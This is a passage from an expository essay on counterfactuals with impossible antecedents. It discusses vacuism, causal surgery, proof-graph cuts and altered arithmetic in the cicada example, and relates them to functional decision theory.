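2. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds, whatever B may be. All counterfactuals that begin with A must therefore have the same truth value.
3. "If A were so, A would be so" is trivially true.
4. All of them are therefore true.

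Williamson also gives a shorter argument. If A could not hold without B, then B would hold if A did. An impossible A could not hold at all, so it could not hold without B, whatever B is. Every counterfactual with an impossible antecedent is therefore true.

Critics have called such conditionals trivial and uninformative, but Williamson replies that we can still learn from them. Suppose someone wonders whether Plato was the same man as Socrates, and a trustworthy friend says that if he had been, 2 + 2 would have been 5. Since 2 + 2 could not have been 5, the listener can conclude that Plato was not Socrates. This is a fair defence of vacuism as an account of meaning, but it offers little to a decision-maker, who would learn from such a conditional only that an action is impossible, not what it would lead to.

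Williamson admits that one can escape the arguments by accepting impossible worlds, as Berto and colleagues do. Step 1 leaves such worlds out, and so does the claim that if A could not hold without B, then it would not. The remaining dispute is whether the drawbacks of accepting them are too great. Williamson objects that it weakens the logic of counterfactuals. Berto and colleagues reply that they lose closure only where the antecedent is impossible, and that their theory was meant to give it up there.

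Berto and colleagues also disagree with Williamson about whether two names for the same thing can be exchanged inside a counterfactual. Hesperus and Phosphorus are both names for Venus. "If Hesperus had not been Phosphorus, Hesperus would not have been Phosphorus" should be true, because its second half repeats its first. Replacing the second "Hesperus" with "Phosphorus" gives "If Hesperus had not been Phosphorus, Phosphorus would not have been Phosphorus". Berto and colleagues consider this false, so they do not allow the exchange. Williamson finds their position highly implausible, because he thinks such exchanges should fail only when we are talking about how someone represents the world, as in "Alice believes that". Berto and colleagues answer that exchanges also fail in claims about what explains what, which need not concern anyone's beliefs.

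This point matters for the fare program, which outputs 0 for "train" and 1 for "bus". Its actual output is 0, so "the program's output" and "0" refer to the same number. If we may substitute one for the other, "if the program's output were 1" becomes "if 0 were 1". Anyone who wants to consider a different output without considering a different arithmetic has to reject this substitution, as Berto's group does.

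Vacuists must also explain why some of these conditionals seem false. Williamson attributes this to a rule of thumb, which McLoone, Grützner and Stuart illustrate in *Counterpossibles in Science* with Nolan's original version of the Hobbes example. We accept that if Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, sick children in the mountains of South America would not have cared. We then reject the claim that they would have cared, because we normally treat the two conditionals as incompatible.

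### An experiment with biologists

McLoone and colleagues tested how scientists judge such conditionals. They recruited 86 biologists, half of whom had doctorates, and showed them the logistic equation, a standard model of population growth:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

N is the size of the population, r its growth rate and K the largest population the habitat can support. The equation treats N as continuous, so a population of rabbits that obeyed it would at times contain a fraction of a rabbit. The experimenters explained what philosophers mean by metaphysical possibility, then asked whether this was metaphysically possible. Of the 69 who answered, 35 said yes and 29 said no.

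The biologists then judged two conditionals about what would happen if some rabbits satisfied the assumptions of the equation:

| Conclusion | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| The population would eventually equal K | 51 | 25 |
| The population would eventually go extinct | 14 | 54 |

If people reasoned as vacuists, those who thought fractional rabbits impossible should have accepted both conditionals. Nobody who accepted either one said they did so because its antecedent was impossible. Participants mostly cited the mathematics, and their answers about extinction were not significantly associated with their views on possibility (p = 0.33).

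Even the objections about K suggest that the 25 were following the mathematics. Some of them said that the population would approach K without reaching it. Under the equation, this is correct for a population that starts below K, though McLoone and colleagues treat it as a misunderstanding.

The evidence against vacuism as a description of how people reason is moderate. Only 68 people gave a verdict on extinction, which is a small sample for showing that two things are unrelated, and all participants saw the questions in the same order. About half of those who answered the question about possibility thought the antecedent was possible, so for them the conditionals were ordinary counterfactuals. Williamson could still defend vacuism as true by saying that the biologists applied the same rule of thumb as everyone else. McLoone and colleagues find this hard to accept, because Williamson does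 not call judgements unreliable when they rest on mathematical reasoning.

The experiment does not involve a false mathematical claim, which is the harder case. Fractional rabbits may be impossible, but the logistic equation is consistent, so the biologists could work out its consequences with ordinary mathematics and no risk of explosion. The semantics that McLoone and colleagues propose likewise requires every world, including the impossible ones, to obey logic and mathematics, and they say that their approach gives no guidance for antecedents that break mathematical laws.

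### What would the conditionals mean?

Someone might still find a logic that permits exactly the inferences we want. In the LessWrong post *Motivating a Semantics of Logical Counterfactuals* (2017), Barnett argues that this would not be enough for functional decision theory. A logic adjusted until it agrees with our intuitions has only those intuitions to support it. Barnett wants an account of what logical counterfactuals mean, so that their meaning can settle which are true.

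In R#, 7 would be 12 if 2 + 2 were 5, but this does not follow if we drop contraction and count only what the equation itself implies. Each system applies its own rules correctly, and the rules do not determine which system describes what would be the case. Impossible worlds do give the counterfactual a meaning, but that meaning is only as definite as the ordering of the worlds.

A reader replied to Barnett that counterfactuals have no reality apart from how we think about them, so we should judge a theory of them by whether it leads to good outcomes. We can compare whole decision procedures this way, but the test is less useful for checking a single conditional about an action the agent never takes, because the agent never sees that action's outcome.

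In *Counterlogicals as Counterconventionals*, Kocurek and Jerzak explain counterfactuals about different logics without the usual impossible worlds. On their account, these counterfactuals shift the interpretation of logical words such as "not" and "or". This suits "if intuitionistic logic were correct, some sentences of the form 'A or not-A' would fail", because we can ask what follows when "or" and "not" work as intuitionists say. It is hard to see how a similar shift could help with the fare program. If we reinterpret "bus" to mean the train, the program does return "bus", but the traveller still pays 40 dollars.

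## Can links between propositions be cut as causes are?

Pearl's surgery changes one variable and recomputes only the variables downstream of it. It meets both requirements when the links between variables are causal. If we could do the same with sentences instead of variables and inferences instead of causal links, we could suppose that 2 + 2 = 5 and change only the sentences that depend on it.

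### Surgery on a causal model

Koppel and Jackson (2020), in *Demystifying Dependence*, use a standard example with three variables, each of which is 1 for yes or 0 for no. R is whether it rained, S is whether the sprinkler ran, and W is whether the grass is wet. Two background conditions, U₁ and U₂, come from outside the model. The equations are:

- R = U₁
- S = U₂ and not R
- W = R or S

Suppose U₁ and U₂ are both 1. It rains, so the sprinkler stays off, and the grass is wet. To find out what would have happened if one variable had been different, we replace its equation with the new value and solve the others again.

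| | R (rain) | S (sprinkler) | W (wet grass) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| R set to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| S set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| W set to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Without the rain, the sprinkler would have come on and the grass would have been wet anyway. In the third row it rains while the sprinkler runs. This does not cause a contradiction, because we have removed the equation that ruled it out. In the last row, drying the grass does not stop the rain, so surgery avoids the kind of backwards inference that misled Eisenstat's agent.

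Surgery is local by construction. The variables can be ordered so that each equation uses only earlier ones, and the equations can be solved in that order. A variable that is not downstream of the altered one keeps its old equation, and none of its inputs is downstream either, so its value stays the same. If D(A) contains the sentences that mention the altered variable or anything downstream of it, two-way locality holds. Explosion can't occur because every variable gets exactly one value. The remaining equations also determine what happens inside D(A), which locality and explosion resistance do not.

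All this works because each variable has its own equation, which we can replace without changing the others. Modellers therefore avoid variables that are linked by logic or definition. In *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011), one variable represents whether Martha says hello and another whether she says it loudly. Setting the first to "no" and the second to "yes" is meaningless. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) gives an example of four variables, measured in hours, that must add up to 24. Nobody can set all four to 7, or change one without changing another, because definition fixes their sum and there is no mechanism behind it to replace.

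*Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) extends causal models to allow non-causal ties between variables, for example that total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds. This requires a new type of intervention that disconnects a variable from its equation. The extension helps us change the total while respecting the sum, but a logical counterfactual may require us to suppose that the sum itself is wrong.

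### Three axioms and a test of provability

Galles and Pearl looked for the general laws of surgery in *An axiomatic characterization of causal counterfactuals* (1998). They studied three:

- Effectiveness: if we set X to x, then X is x.
- Composition: if setting X to x would make W equal w, then setting W to w as well makes no further difference.
- Reversibility: suppose that, with X set to x, setting W to w would make Y equal y, and setting Y to y would make W equal w. Then setting X to x is enough to make Y equal y.

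The lawn example illustrates composition. Stopping the rain would turn the sprinkler on, so if we stop the rain and also turn the sprinkler on by hand, the grass is just as wet as if we had only stopped the rain.

Reversibility matters only when there is feedback, because in models without loops it follows from the other axioms, as Halpern (2000) notes in *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning*. In models with loops, it holds as long as the equations have exactly one solution after every intervention, but it can fail otherwise. For example, suppose W and Y copy each other, with the equations W = Y and Y = W. Setting either to 1 makes the other 1, but if we leave both alone, they could both be 0.

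Galles and Pearl found that effectiveness and composition also hold in Lewis's nearest-worlds account, but reversibility does not. In May 2015, a participant in a workshop on decision theory proposed the three axioms as a sanity check for logical counterfactuals. Under the first candidate, "if x were so, y would be so" is true when PA proves "x implies y", written □(x → y).

Effectiveness holds because PA proves that x implies x. For composition, suppose that PA proves that x implies w. Then "x" and "x and w" are equivalent in PA, so the same sentences follow from both. Reversibility becomes:

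If □((x and w) → y) and □((x and y) → w), then □(x → y).

Together, the two premises mean that PA proves that, given x, the sentences w and y are either both true or both false. The premises allow both to be false. The participant concluded that reversibility holds for a given x, y and w exactly when PA proves "x implies y, or x implies w".

That condition is sufficient, since it rules out the case where x is true and both w and y are false, but it is not necessary. The derivation treats "PA proves that p implies q" as equivalent to "if PA proves p, then PA proves q". The first entails the second, but the second can be true just because PA does not prove p.

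As a counterexample, let x be "0 = 0", w be "0 = 1" and y be "PA is consistent". PA does not prove that y implies w, because it would then prove its own inconsistency. One premise of reversibility is therefore false, so reversibility holds automatically. But "x implies y, or x implies w" is equivalent to "PA is consistent", which PA can't prove, so the participant's condition fails.

Reversibility fails for some sentences. With x and y as before, let w be "PA does not prove 0 = 2". PA proves that w and y are equivalent, so both premises hold, but PA does not prove y. The sentences w and y behave like the variables that copy each other.

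The test is least useful for antecedents that PA refutes, which are the ones that cause trouble. If PA refutes x, it proves that x implies every sentence, so all three axioms hold without exception and an account that explodes passes the test. Halpern's list has a further axiom, that no variable takes two different values at once. Its logical counterpart is that x never implies both y and not-y, and this does fail when PA refutes x. The three axioms don't test locality either, because they don't specify which propositions are downstream of which.

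### From causes to inferences

In *Towards a Formalisation of Logical Counterfactuals*, the LessWrong user Bunthut describes why the obvious way to copy causal surgery in logic fails. That way would be to draw a graph with a point for every sentence and an arrow for every inference. To suppose that a theorem is false, we would mark it false and recompute whatever its arrows lead to.

First, cutting a theorem leaves its double negation in place. If we cut "2 + 2 = 4" but leave "it is not the case that 2 + 2 is not 4", we can still prove from the second sentence everything we could prove from the first.

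Arrows also can't show how premises combine. When we infer B from A and "if A then B", B needs an arrow from each premise, and both premises are necessary. B also needs two arrows when it has two separate proofs, though either proof is enough. In the causal model, the equation W = R or S specifies how the causes combine. Darmani, who commented on the post, suggested using hypergraphs, in which a single link can join several premises to a conclusion. Bunthut replied that representing several premises was not the difficulty. It is hard to separate what follows from the hypothesis from what does not when an inference can combine premises of both kinds.

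The graph also has loops. We can infer 5 = 4 from 4 = 5 and 4 = 5 from 5 = 4, so the result of recomputing may depend on where we start.

Finally, a theorem has many proofs, and supposing it false requires blocking all of them. Bunthut imagines a system that derives theorems one by one and, when it is about to derive X, derives not-X instead. It then continues as usual and soon derives X by another route, which contradicts not-X.

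This problem is much milder for observed facts. *KOS-TL (Knowledge Operation System Type Logic)* (2026) describes a system that tests whether a conclusion needs a fact by deleting that fact from its axioms and looking for another proof. The remaining axioms normally can't prove a deleted observation, but they can still prove a deleted theorem of arithmetic.

### What it takes to avoid loops

*Optimal and Causal Counterfactual Worlds* contains a theorem about which accounts of logical counterfactuals can follow a graph without loops. It assumes, as before, that C(A) contains A and that, if A is true, C(A) is the set of truths. An account follows a graph if, whenever C(A) differs from the truth on a sentence, the arrows lead from A to that sentence through others on which C(A) also differs from the truth.

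By the theorem, an account follows some loop-free graph if and only if it has no nontrivial cycle. In the simplest kind of nontrivial cycle, A would hold if B did and B would hold if A did, but C(A) and C(B) differ. A program and its exact copy may be an example, since if either had returned "bus", presumably the other would have too. A loop-free graph can accommodate this only if the two suppositions lead to the same set of sentences.

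The theorem also shows that following a loop-free graph is equivalent to ranking all sets of sentences and choosing the best one that contains A. Surgery on a graph therefore allows the same accounts as a ranking of possible and impossible worlds. Surgery improves on a ranking only if we have independent grounds for drawing the arrows. A commenter noted that Pearl made a similar point against Lewis. Pearl found Lewis's ordering of worlds too arbitrary and took the graph from the structure of the problem.

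In another comment on the post, a reader suggested taking the arrows from the first proof of each theorem that a chosen theorem-prover finds. As with Mathlib's recorded proofs, the graph then contains no false sentences. If we give the prover a false sentence as an axiom, it will eventually prove a contradiction, and after that its graph will not resemble the original.

### Proofs as paths

Bunthut starts from a reformulation of logic by Donald Hobson, in which every rule turns one sentence into a logically equivalent one. For example, A can become "not not-A" or "A and A", and "A and B" can become "B and A". A proof is a path of such replacements from ⊤, which stands for a sentence that is always true, to the theorem.

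No rule has more than one premise, so an inference from two premises has to start by joining them with "and". To get B from A and "if A then B":

1. A and (if A then B)
2. A and (not-A or B), which is what "if A then B" means here.
3. (A and not-A) or (A and B), by distributing "and" over "or".
4. A and B, since "A and not-A" is a contradiction and drops out.

This leaves A attached to B. Since every replacement is reversible, we can remove the leftovers at the end of a proof. We copy the conclusion, reverse the proof from the original until only ⊤ remains, and drop the ⊤. Hobson proves that these paths reach every theorem of propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". To include arithmetic, we can add rules that link its axioms to ⊤.

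The reformulation handles multiple premises but makes loops unavoidable. The links no longer have a direction, so a proposition comes before or after another only by its position on a path from ⊤. Every theorem is connected to every other theorem, and the sentences that the theory refutes form a second connected region around ⊥, the symbol for a contradiction.

### Cutting every path

Bunthut's solution is to cut so many sentences that no path can get round them. The construction works as follows:

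1. Choose a true sentence e and ask whether it would still hold.
2. Choose a set of sentences, the cut, such that every path from ⊤ to e passes through at least one of them. The cut must not contain e or any superfluous member.
3. Let B be the set of sentences that we can reach from ⊤ without passing through the cut.
4. Forbid every step from B to a member of the cut or to the negation of a member. If a step replaces one expression with another, forbid that replacement everywhere else as well.
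5. For each member of the cut, decide whether to suppose it true or false, and link either it or its negation directly to ⊤.
6. If no path now leads from ⊤ to ⊥, see whether one leads to e or to not-e. Whichever it reaches is what would hold under the suppositions in step 5.

We can work through a small example with the fare program. Suppose that the only links are these:

- ⊤ — "40 is less than 55" — "the program returns train" — "the traveller pays 40 dollars"
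- ⊤ — "2 + 2 = 4"

Equivalent sentences have equivalent negations, so there is also a chain of falsehoods:

- ⊥ — "40 is not less than 55" — "the program does not return train" — "the traveller does not pay 40 dollars"

Let e be "the traveller pays 40 dollars", and let the cut contain only "the program returns train". B then contains ⊤, "40 is less than 55" and "2 + 2 = 4". We forbid replacing "40 is less than 55" with "the program returns train", and link "the program does not return train" to ⊤. From there, a path leads to "the traveller does not pay 40 dollars". No path leads to ⊥, so if the program had not returned "train", the traveller would not have paid 40 dollars.

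The example also shows why step 4 forbids the replacement everywhere. If we had removed only the link in the first chain, we could still have gone from "the program does not return train" to "40 is not less than 55", and from there to ⊥.

"40 is less than 55" and "2 + 2 = 4" are still connected to ⊤, as locality requires. Strictly, the construction does not determine the truth value of "2 + 2 = 4", because its proof never passes through the cut. But we could add a rule that everything in B stays true. One-way locality would then hold by construction, and D(A) would contain every truth whose proofs all pass through the cut.

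With all of Hobson's rules, the cut has to be much larger. A path can go from "40 is less than 55" to its double negation, then to "it is not the case that the program does not return train", and eventually to e, without passing through "the program returns train". The cut must block that path and the paths through "the program returns train and ⊤" and infinitely many other variants. We also have to choose a truth value for each proposition in the cut. If we suppose that "the program returns train" is false but its double negation is true, a path leads to ⊥ and we get no verdict.

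### Where the construction stops

A logical counterfactual starts from one antecedent, but Bunthut's construction needs a whole cut and a truth value for each of its members. Bunthut could not find a way to get these from the antecedent alone, and the post ends there. Even in the small example, "40 is less than 55" would have been an equally good cut for the same e. With that cut, the traveller again would not pay 40 dollars, but arithmetic would have changed too.

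The cut does not always contain the sentence we are supposing false. Suppose that a second computer runs a copy of the program, and add a link from "40 is less than 55" to "the copy returns train". The path to the copy's output goes through the comparison of the fares and bypasses the original's output, so "the original returns train" is superfluous in any cut for the copy, and step 2 excludes it. If we adopt the rule that everything in B stays true, the copy would still have returned "train" even if the original had not.

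An agent who reasoned like this in Newcomb's problem would treat the predictor's model of her as fixed and take both boxes. Cutting at "40 is less than 55" would change both outputs, but only by changing arithmetic. To get the answer that functional decision theorists want, we can insert the sentence "the function gives train for 40 and 55" between the comparison and both outputs, and cut there. The new sentence is provably equivalent to its neighbours, so it lets us prove nothing new about the fares or either program, and it changes the counterfactual only because of where we put it.

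Bunthut hoped that further conditions would narrow the choice of cut. We could look for restrictions on the cut that always yield a definite answer, or draw on what counterfactuals must do in game theory. We would then have to prove that all the remaining cuts give the same answer. Bunthut also allowed that the antecedent alone may not determine an answer, in which case we would need to know more about the context of the question.

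### Could logic alone choose the cut?

There is a simple argument that provability can't settle the matter. Suppose an account treats provably equivalent antecedents alike, so that C(A) and C(B) are the same whenever PA proves A and B equivalent. If PA refutes two sentences, it also proves them equivalent, so "2 divides 17", "the program returns bus" and "2 + 2 = 5" must all have the same set. Since C(A) always contains A, this set contains every sentence that PA refutes. The account then fails strong explosion resistance and two-way locality, unless every refutable sentence depends on every other.

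An account that avoids this must distinguish between sentences that PA proves equivalent. It could distinguish them by how they are written or how they are proved, but both vary with the choice of formal system. Hobson gives two systems for the whole numbers. One has symbols for adding 1 and subtracting 1, and the other has symbols that amount to adding 2, subtracting 3 and adding 5. Getting from 0 to 1 takes one symbol in the first system and three in the second (add 2, add 2, subtract 3). Whether a cut looks natural or contrived may therefore depend on the system.

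Hobson worked out a test for when two systems are trivial variants of each other. Roughly, they are if each symbol of either system can be translated into the other without changing which expressions are provably equal. The hope was to consider all the equivalent systems and give more weight to simpler ones. The argument from provable equivalence does not rule this out, since a weighted average could still distinguish one refutable sentence from another. But the result would depend on how we measure simplicity.

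Koppel and Jackson came to a related conclusion about computer programs. They defined exactly what it means for one part of a program to depend on another, based on Halpern and Pearl's theory of causation. An intervention changes one step of a program's run and then lets the run continue. One of their examples applies this to a formal derivation. A type checker checks a program's definitions in order, making sure each is well formed given the earlier ones. If we force the check of a definition F to fail, the check of a later definition G that uses F fails too.

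This cut works on something close to a proof because the checker handles each definition once, in a fixed order, and never searches for another way to establish F. An ordinary proof search has no such order. For proofs that a program meets its specification, Koppel and Jackson find that open-ended search fits their definition poorly, so they change the programming language until each step has only one possible result.

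Koppel and Jackson also found that what depends on what varies with the changes we allow. In one example, the first part of a program sets a number to 1, though its specification allows 1, 2 or 3. The second part doubles the number, and the result must be less than 10. If we may replace the first part with any code that meets its specification, the result is at most 6, so the requirement does not depend on that code. If we may also change the specification, the number could be 5 and the result 10, so the requirement does depend on the specification. They conclude that a program's text does not generally contain enough information to determine dependence, and argue that any definition based on the text alone will be flawed because the programmer's intentions affect which changes are possible.

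Some suppositions are also too vague to carry out as interventions. Koppel and Jackson consider a program that tends to crash when a text is longer than 1,000 characters. To test whether the length causes the crashes, we have to choose a longer text, and the result may depend on which one we choose. If the program stores the length separately, we could change just that number, but the program would then crash because the number no longer matched the text. "17 is not prime" raises the same difficulty, since we must either choose a divisor for 17 or accept a composite number that has none.

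The antecedent "the fare program returns bus" could be true because someone overwrote the program's output after the comparison, because its code picked the larger number instead of the smaller, or because it misread the train fare as 60 dollars. In the first case, the copy on the second computer would be unaffected. In the second, the copy would also return "bus" if it had the same code, and both would recommend the more expensive fare on every other route. In the third, the copy would return "bus" only if it had misread the fare too.

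## How much mathematics can be held fixed?

The three faulty runs of the fare program differ in which facts they leave unchanged. For Baron and colleagues, choosing those facts is the first step in evaluating any counterfactual, whether it concerns rocks, biology or mathematics. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Choose some facts to hold fixed.
2. Change the facts that the antecedent mentions.
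3. Trace the effects of the change through everything not held fixed.

Suppose Suzy throws a rock and breaks a bottle. To find out what would have happened if she hadn't, we might hold fixed everything up to just before the throw, assume that she doesn't throw, and work out what happens next. If we also held the future fixed, the bottle would break although no rock hit it, and if we held the throw itself fixed, we would contradict our assumption.

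For mathematics, they add a rule about how much to hold fixed. We start by holding a large part of number theory fixed and make the change. If a contradiction results, we hold less fixed and try again, stopping at the largest amount that produces no contradiction. They want a "surgical strike" on one number, with the effects on the rest of mathematics kept as local as consistency allows.

Baron and colleagues use the procedure to answer the argument that all numbers would be equal if 5 + 7 were 13. Suppose John wore a green jacket for a photo shoot, and someone asks what would have happened if he had worn his blue one. It would be silly to reply that the blue jacket would have been green, since he wore the green one, and so blue would have been green. This reply keeps the fact that John wore the green jacket, which the supposition was meant to replace. They say the argument about 5 + 7 makes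 the same mistake when it keeps 5 + 7 = 12 and all the usual rules.

They concede that if John had worn the blue jacket, the green one would have been somewhere else, but that it is unclear what would change in arithmetic. It might be 5 + 7 = 12, the rule that lets us subtract the same number from both sides, or the law that any two numbers give the same result when multiplied by 0. In their view, this means at most that mathematics requires more decisions, or harder ones. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks the collapse is unavoidable, since nothing forces us to keep every premise. But the arithmetical case still requires much more revision than a change of jacket, because we have to reject a premise or a rule in every proof that 5 + 7 is not 13.

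### Cicadas and a changed multiplication table

Their main example comes from the philosopher Alan Baker. Some North American cicadas emerge every 13 years and others every 17. Ecological conditions limit their life cycles to between 12 and 18 years, and their predators are assumed to have regular cycles too. A cicada with a 14-year cycle would coincide with predators that have cycles of 1, 2, 7 or 14 years. A 13-year cicada coincides only with those that have cycles of 1 or 13 years, because 13 is prime. So the primeness of 13 seems to help explain why some cicadas have 13-year cycles.

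Baron and colleagues want to express this explanation as a counterfactual, and they need some counterfactuals about factors to be true and others false:

| If this were so | Would the cicadas lack 13-year cycles? |
|---|---|
| 13 also had the factors 2 and 6 | Yes, because they would meet more predators |
| 12 also had the factors 5 and 7 | No, because a 12-year cycle would only become worse |
| 13 also had the factors 19 and 23 | No, because ecological conditions rule out predators with such long cycles |

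To evaluate the first, they replace multiplication with an operation they call multiplication*, which gives the same results except that 2 multiplied* by 6 is 13. They hold fixed the correspondence between numbers and the lengths of cicada life cycles in years. Thirteen years then divides into six two-year periods, so 13-year cicadas would meet predators with two-year cycles, and evolution would not have favoured the 13-year cycle.

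Baron, Colyvan and Ripley can't hold fixed every correspondence between numbers and the world, because a change to the numbers could then change the laws of physics. If it turned the inverse square law of gravity into an inverse cube law, galaxies would not form and there would be no cicadas. They therefore hold fixed only the correspondence that the question concerns. They don't try to justify this choice, because they assume from the start which counterfactuals are true and ask what they must hold fixed to get those results.

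Multiplication* is consistent. We can assign any output we like to each pair of numbers, and the natural numbers with this operation form a perfectly definite structure. C(A) can therefore contain everything true in that structure and be closed under classical logic without exploding. The change also looks extremely local, since only one product in the table is different. But the laws that connect the products no longer hold:

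- 2 × (2 × 3) = 2 × 6 = 13, but (2 × 2) × 3 = 4 × 3 = 12.
- 2 × (5 + 1) = 2 × 6 = 13, but 2 × 5 + 2 × 1 = 10 + 2 = 12.

The first line breaks the associative law, which says that moving the brackets in a product doesn't change the result. The second breaks the distributive law, which lets us multiply a sum by multiplying each part and adding the results. Also, 2 no longer divides 12, because 2 × 6 is no longer 12, even though 2 divides 4 and 4 divides 12.

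PA defines multiplication by the rule x × Sy = x × y + x, so this rule must have exceptions too. It would make 2 × 6 equal to 2 × 5 + 2, which is 12. If 2 × 6 is 13, it would also make 2 × 7 equal to 15 instead of 14. If 6 × 2 is also 13, the rule fails twice more. Every other instance still holds, and these four exceptions are enough to block every disproof of 2 × 6 = 13.

Baron and colleagues also draw a diagram of the cicada case and treat it as a causal model. One point stands for "13 and 17 share no factor with 2 or 3". It depends on three others, which stand for the claims that 13 is prime, that 17 is prime, and that primes share no factors with other numbers. Surgery on that first point leaves 13 prime but gives the cicadas a different life cycle. This works smoothly because the diagram contains only one route to the altered fact and leaves out others, such as the calculation that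 13 divided by 2 leaves a remainder of 1.

### Keeping the laws instead

Someone might care more about preserving the associative law than the individual products. If 2 × 6 were 13, and 2 × 2 and 2 × 3 stayed the same, the law would require 4 × 3 to be 13 as well. It would also require 2 × (2 × 6) to equal (2 × 2) × 6, so 2 × 13 would have to equal 4 × 6. In ordinary arithmetic these products are 26 and 24, so at least one of them has to change, and the law does not determine which.

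A tidy solution is to swap 12 and 13 throughout the multiplication table. Then 2 × 2 × 3 is 13, 12 is prime, 2 × 12 is 26, and 2 × 13 is 24. The associative law holds again, and every number greater than 1 has a unique prime factorization. However, infinitely many products have changed.

The distributive law is harder to save. Since 6 is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1, the law makes 2 × 6 equal to six copies of 2 × 1 added together, and six equal whole numbers cannot add up to 13. So if addition stays as it is, no multiplication that obeys the law can make 2 × 6 equal 13, however many other products we change. We could swap 12 and 13 in addition as well, so that 11 + 1 and 5 + 7 are both 13. Every general law then still holds, but 13 comes straight after 11, and 12 comes after 13.

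| What we keep | What we give up |
|---|---|
| Addition, and every product except 2 × 6 | The associative and distributive laws, and unique factorisation into primes |
| Addition, the associative law and unique factorisation | The distributive law and infinitely many products |
| All the general laws | The order of 12 and 13, with infinitely many sums and products |

We can't combine the first two rows, because the altered table violates the associative law if all the other products stay the same. So there is more than one maximal set of mathematical statements to hold fixed, and the instruction to keep as much as possible doesn't determine which one to use. Counting changes helps only if we have already decided whether changing a product counts as much as changing a law.

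### Letting the purpose decide

Baron and colleagues foresaw that there might be several maximal amounts of mathematics that can be held fixed. They say we should then pick the one that interests us, and that the context of the question determines our interests. Someone who studies cicadas wants to know which cycle lengths share factors with shorter ones, and has little need for the associative law. An algebraist who wonders how numbers would factorise might insist on keeping that law and accept a different table.

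The cicada researcher's interests still don't fully determine which mathematics to hold fixed. Under multiplication*, 12 keeps the factors 3 and 4, so a 12-year cycle would remain a poor one. If we swap 12 and 13 throughout the table, 12 becomes prime, and some cicadas might have evolved 12-year cycles. Both versions imply that no cicadas would have 13-year cycles, but they imply different things about what would have happened instead.

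An agent facing Newcomb's problem wants to get as much money as possible. When she supposes that her decision function returns something it does not, she can hold fixed either the output of the predictor's model or the truth that the model and her function always agree, but not both. Either choice is consistent, and neither preserves everything the other does. She takes both boxes if she holds the model's output fixed, and one box if she holds the agreement fixed. Her goal doesn't determine which to hold fixed, because she is still trying to find out which action brings more money.

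The procedure is also hard to automate. We know that multiplication* is consistent because we can describe the structure it belongs to. Without such a structure, a program would have to search for contradictions, and failing to find one so far does not prove that none exists.

Baron and colleagues accept that removing one contradiction may produce others, perhaps without end. They recommend removing only the contradictions that matter to the question, and compare this to pushing a lump in a carpet away from the area we care about. After all, someone who supposes that Suzy did not throw the rock seldom asks how her arm could have moved without throwing it. But if C(A) contains a contradiction anywhere and is closed under classical logic, it contains every sentence. A reasoner who leaves a contradiction in place must therefore give up closure and avoid certain inferences, and the procedure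 does not specify which.

### Kasirzadeh's objections

The most detailed criticism comes from Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Counter Countermathematical Explanations*, who raises three objections. One is that there is no clear way to avoid contradictions. Writing × for multiplication*, Kasirzadeh argues:

1. 2 × 6 = 13.
2. 2 × 3 = 6.
3. So 2 × 2 × 3 = 13.
4. 3 × 4 = 12.
5. 2 × 2 = 4.
6. So 2 × 2 × 3 = 12.

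Lines 3 and 6 appear to contradict each other only because they leave out the brackets. Line 3 is about 2 × (2 × 3), and line 6 is about (2 × 2) × 3. The associative law would make these equal, but it does not hold under multiplication*. Kasirzadeh considers forbidding the substitution of equals for equals, removing 12 from the numbers, and denying that 2 × 3 = 6 or 2 × 2 = 4, and finds each too damaging. Giving up the associative law is another option, and it removes the contradiction.

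The rest of the objection is stronger. Baron and colleagues wrote that multiplication* would preserve the theorems of multiplication, apart from any disruption from changing the factors of 13. Kasirzadeh points out that it violates the theorem that every number greater than 1 has exactly one factorisation into primes, since 2, 2 and 3 now produce both 12 and 13. Much of number theory depends on that theorem. Kasirzadeh asks what would become of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, and why mathematics so distant from ours should tell us anything about cicadas. We can answer some questions of this kind in the altered structure. For instance, 13 now counts as even, and it is the sum of the primes 2 and 11. But we would have to check each theorem to learn whether it survives.

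Baron and colleagues mention logics that tolerate contradictions but see no need for them here. Kasirzadeh doubts that such logics would help, because tolerating some contradictions does not show that "13 is prime and not prime" is harmless. If we supposed this in Priest's LP and kept all the truths of arithmetic, all numbers from 12 up would be equal, so a 13-year cycle would be as long as a 17-year one. Supposing that 2 + 2 = 5 made all numbers from 4 up equal in the same way.

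Kasirzadeh next objects that the effects of the change sometimes cannot be traced in a meaningful way. Baron and colleagues say that if 13 had the factors 19 and 23, the cicadas would keep their 13-year cycles because their environment contains no predators with such long cycles. Kasirzadeh replies that this answer comes from ecology and does not follow from the change in 13. Ordinary counterfactuals depend on background facts in the same way. For example, whether the bottle would have survived depends on whether anyone else was throwing rocks. But Kasirzadeh adds that if 13 years could be divided into periods of 23 years, an animal able to live for 13 years could presumably live for 23. The ecological limit on predators' cycles might then change too, and Baron and colleagues give no reason to hold it fixed.

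Kasirzadeh also considers another way for 13 not to be prime, in which its only factor is 1. A 13-year cicada would then coincide with even fewer predators, so it would keep its cycle. So whether "If 13 were not prime, the cicadas would not have 13-year cycles" is true may depend on how 13 stops being prime. Kasirzadeh suggests that losing one factor is a smaller change than gaining two. But it is a larger change if we count products. Factors come in pairs, so if 1 were the only factor of 13, 1 × 1 would have to be 13 and 1 × 13 would have to be something else. That changes two products, while multiplication* changes one. Counting factors and counting products rank the changes differently, which supports Kasirzadeh's complaint that there is no principled measure of closeness.

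The remaining objection is that supposing mathematics different has no explanatory benefit. We can run simulations or look at similar cases to learn what happens if Suzy does not throw the rock, and this helps us predict and control events. We can't do the same for the primeness of 13, so we have only our intuitions. Kasirzadeh suspects that Baron and colleagues chose multiplication* because it gives the answer they expected, and that another operation could have given the opposite answer. Kasirzadeh would hold mathematics fixed and vary the ecology instead. If conditions had limited the cicadas to cycles of 14 to 16 years, they would not have had 13-year cycles, and such conditions are possible.

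This last objection matters most for decision-making. A philosopher of explanation can look for a procedure that reproduces agreed verdicts about cicadas, but a program working out what would follow from an action it does not take has no agreed verdict to start from.

### Three consecutive numbers

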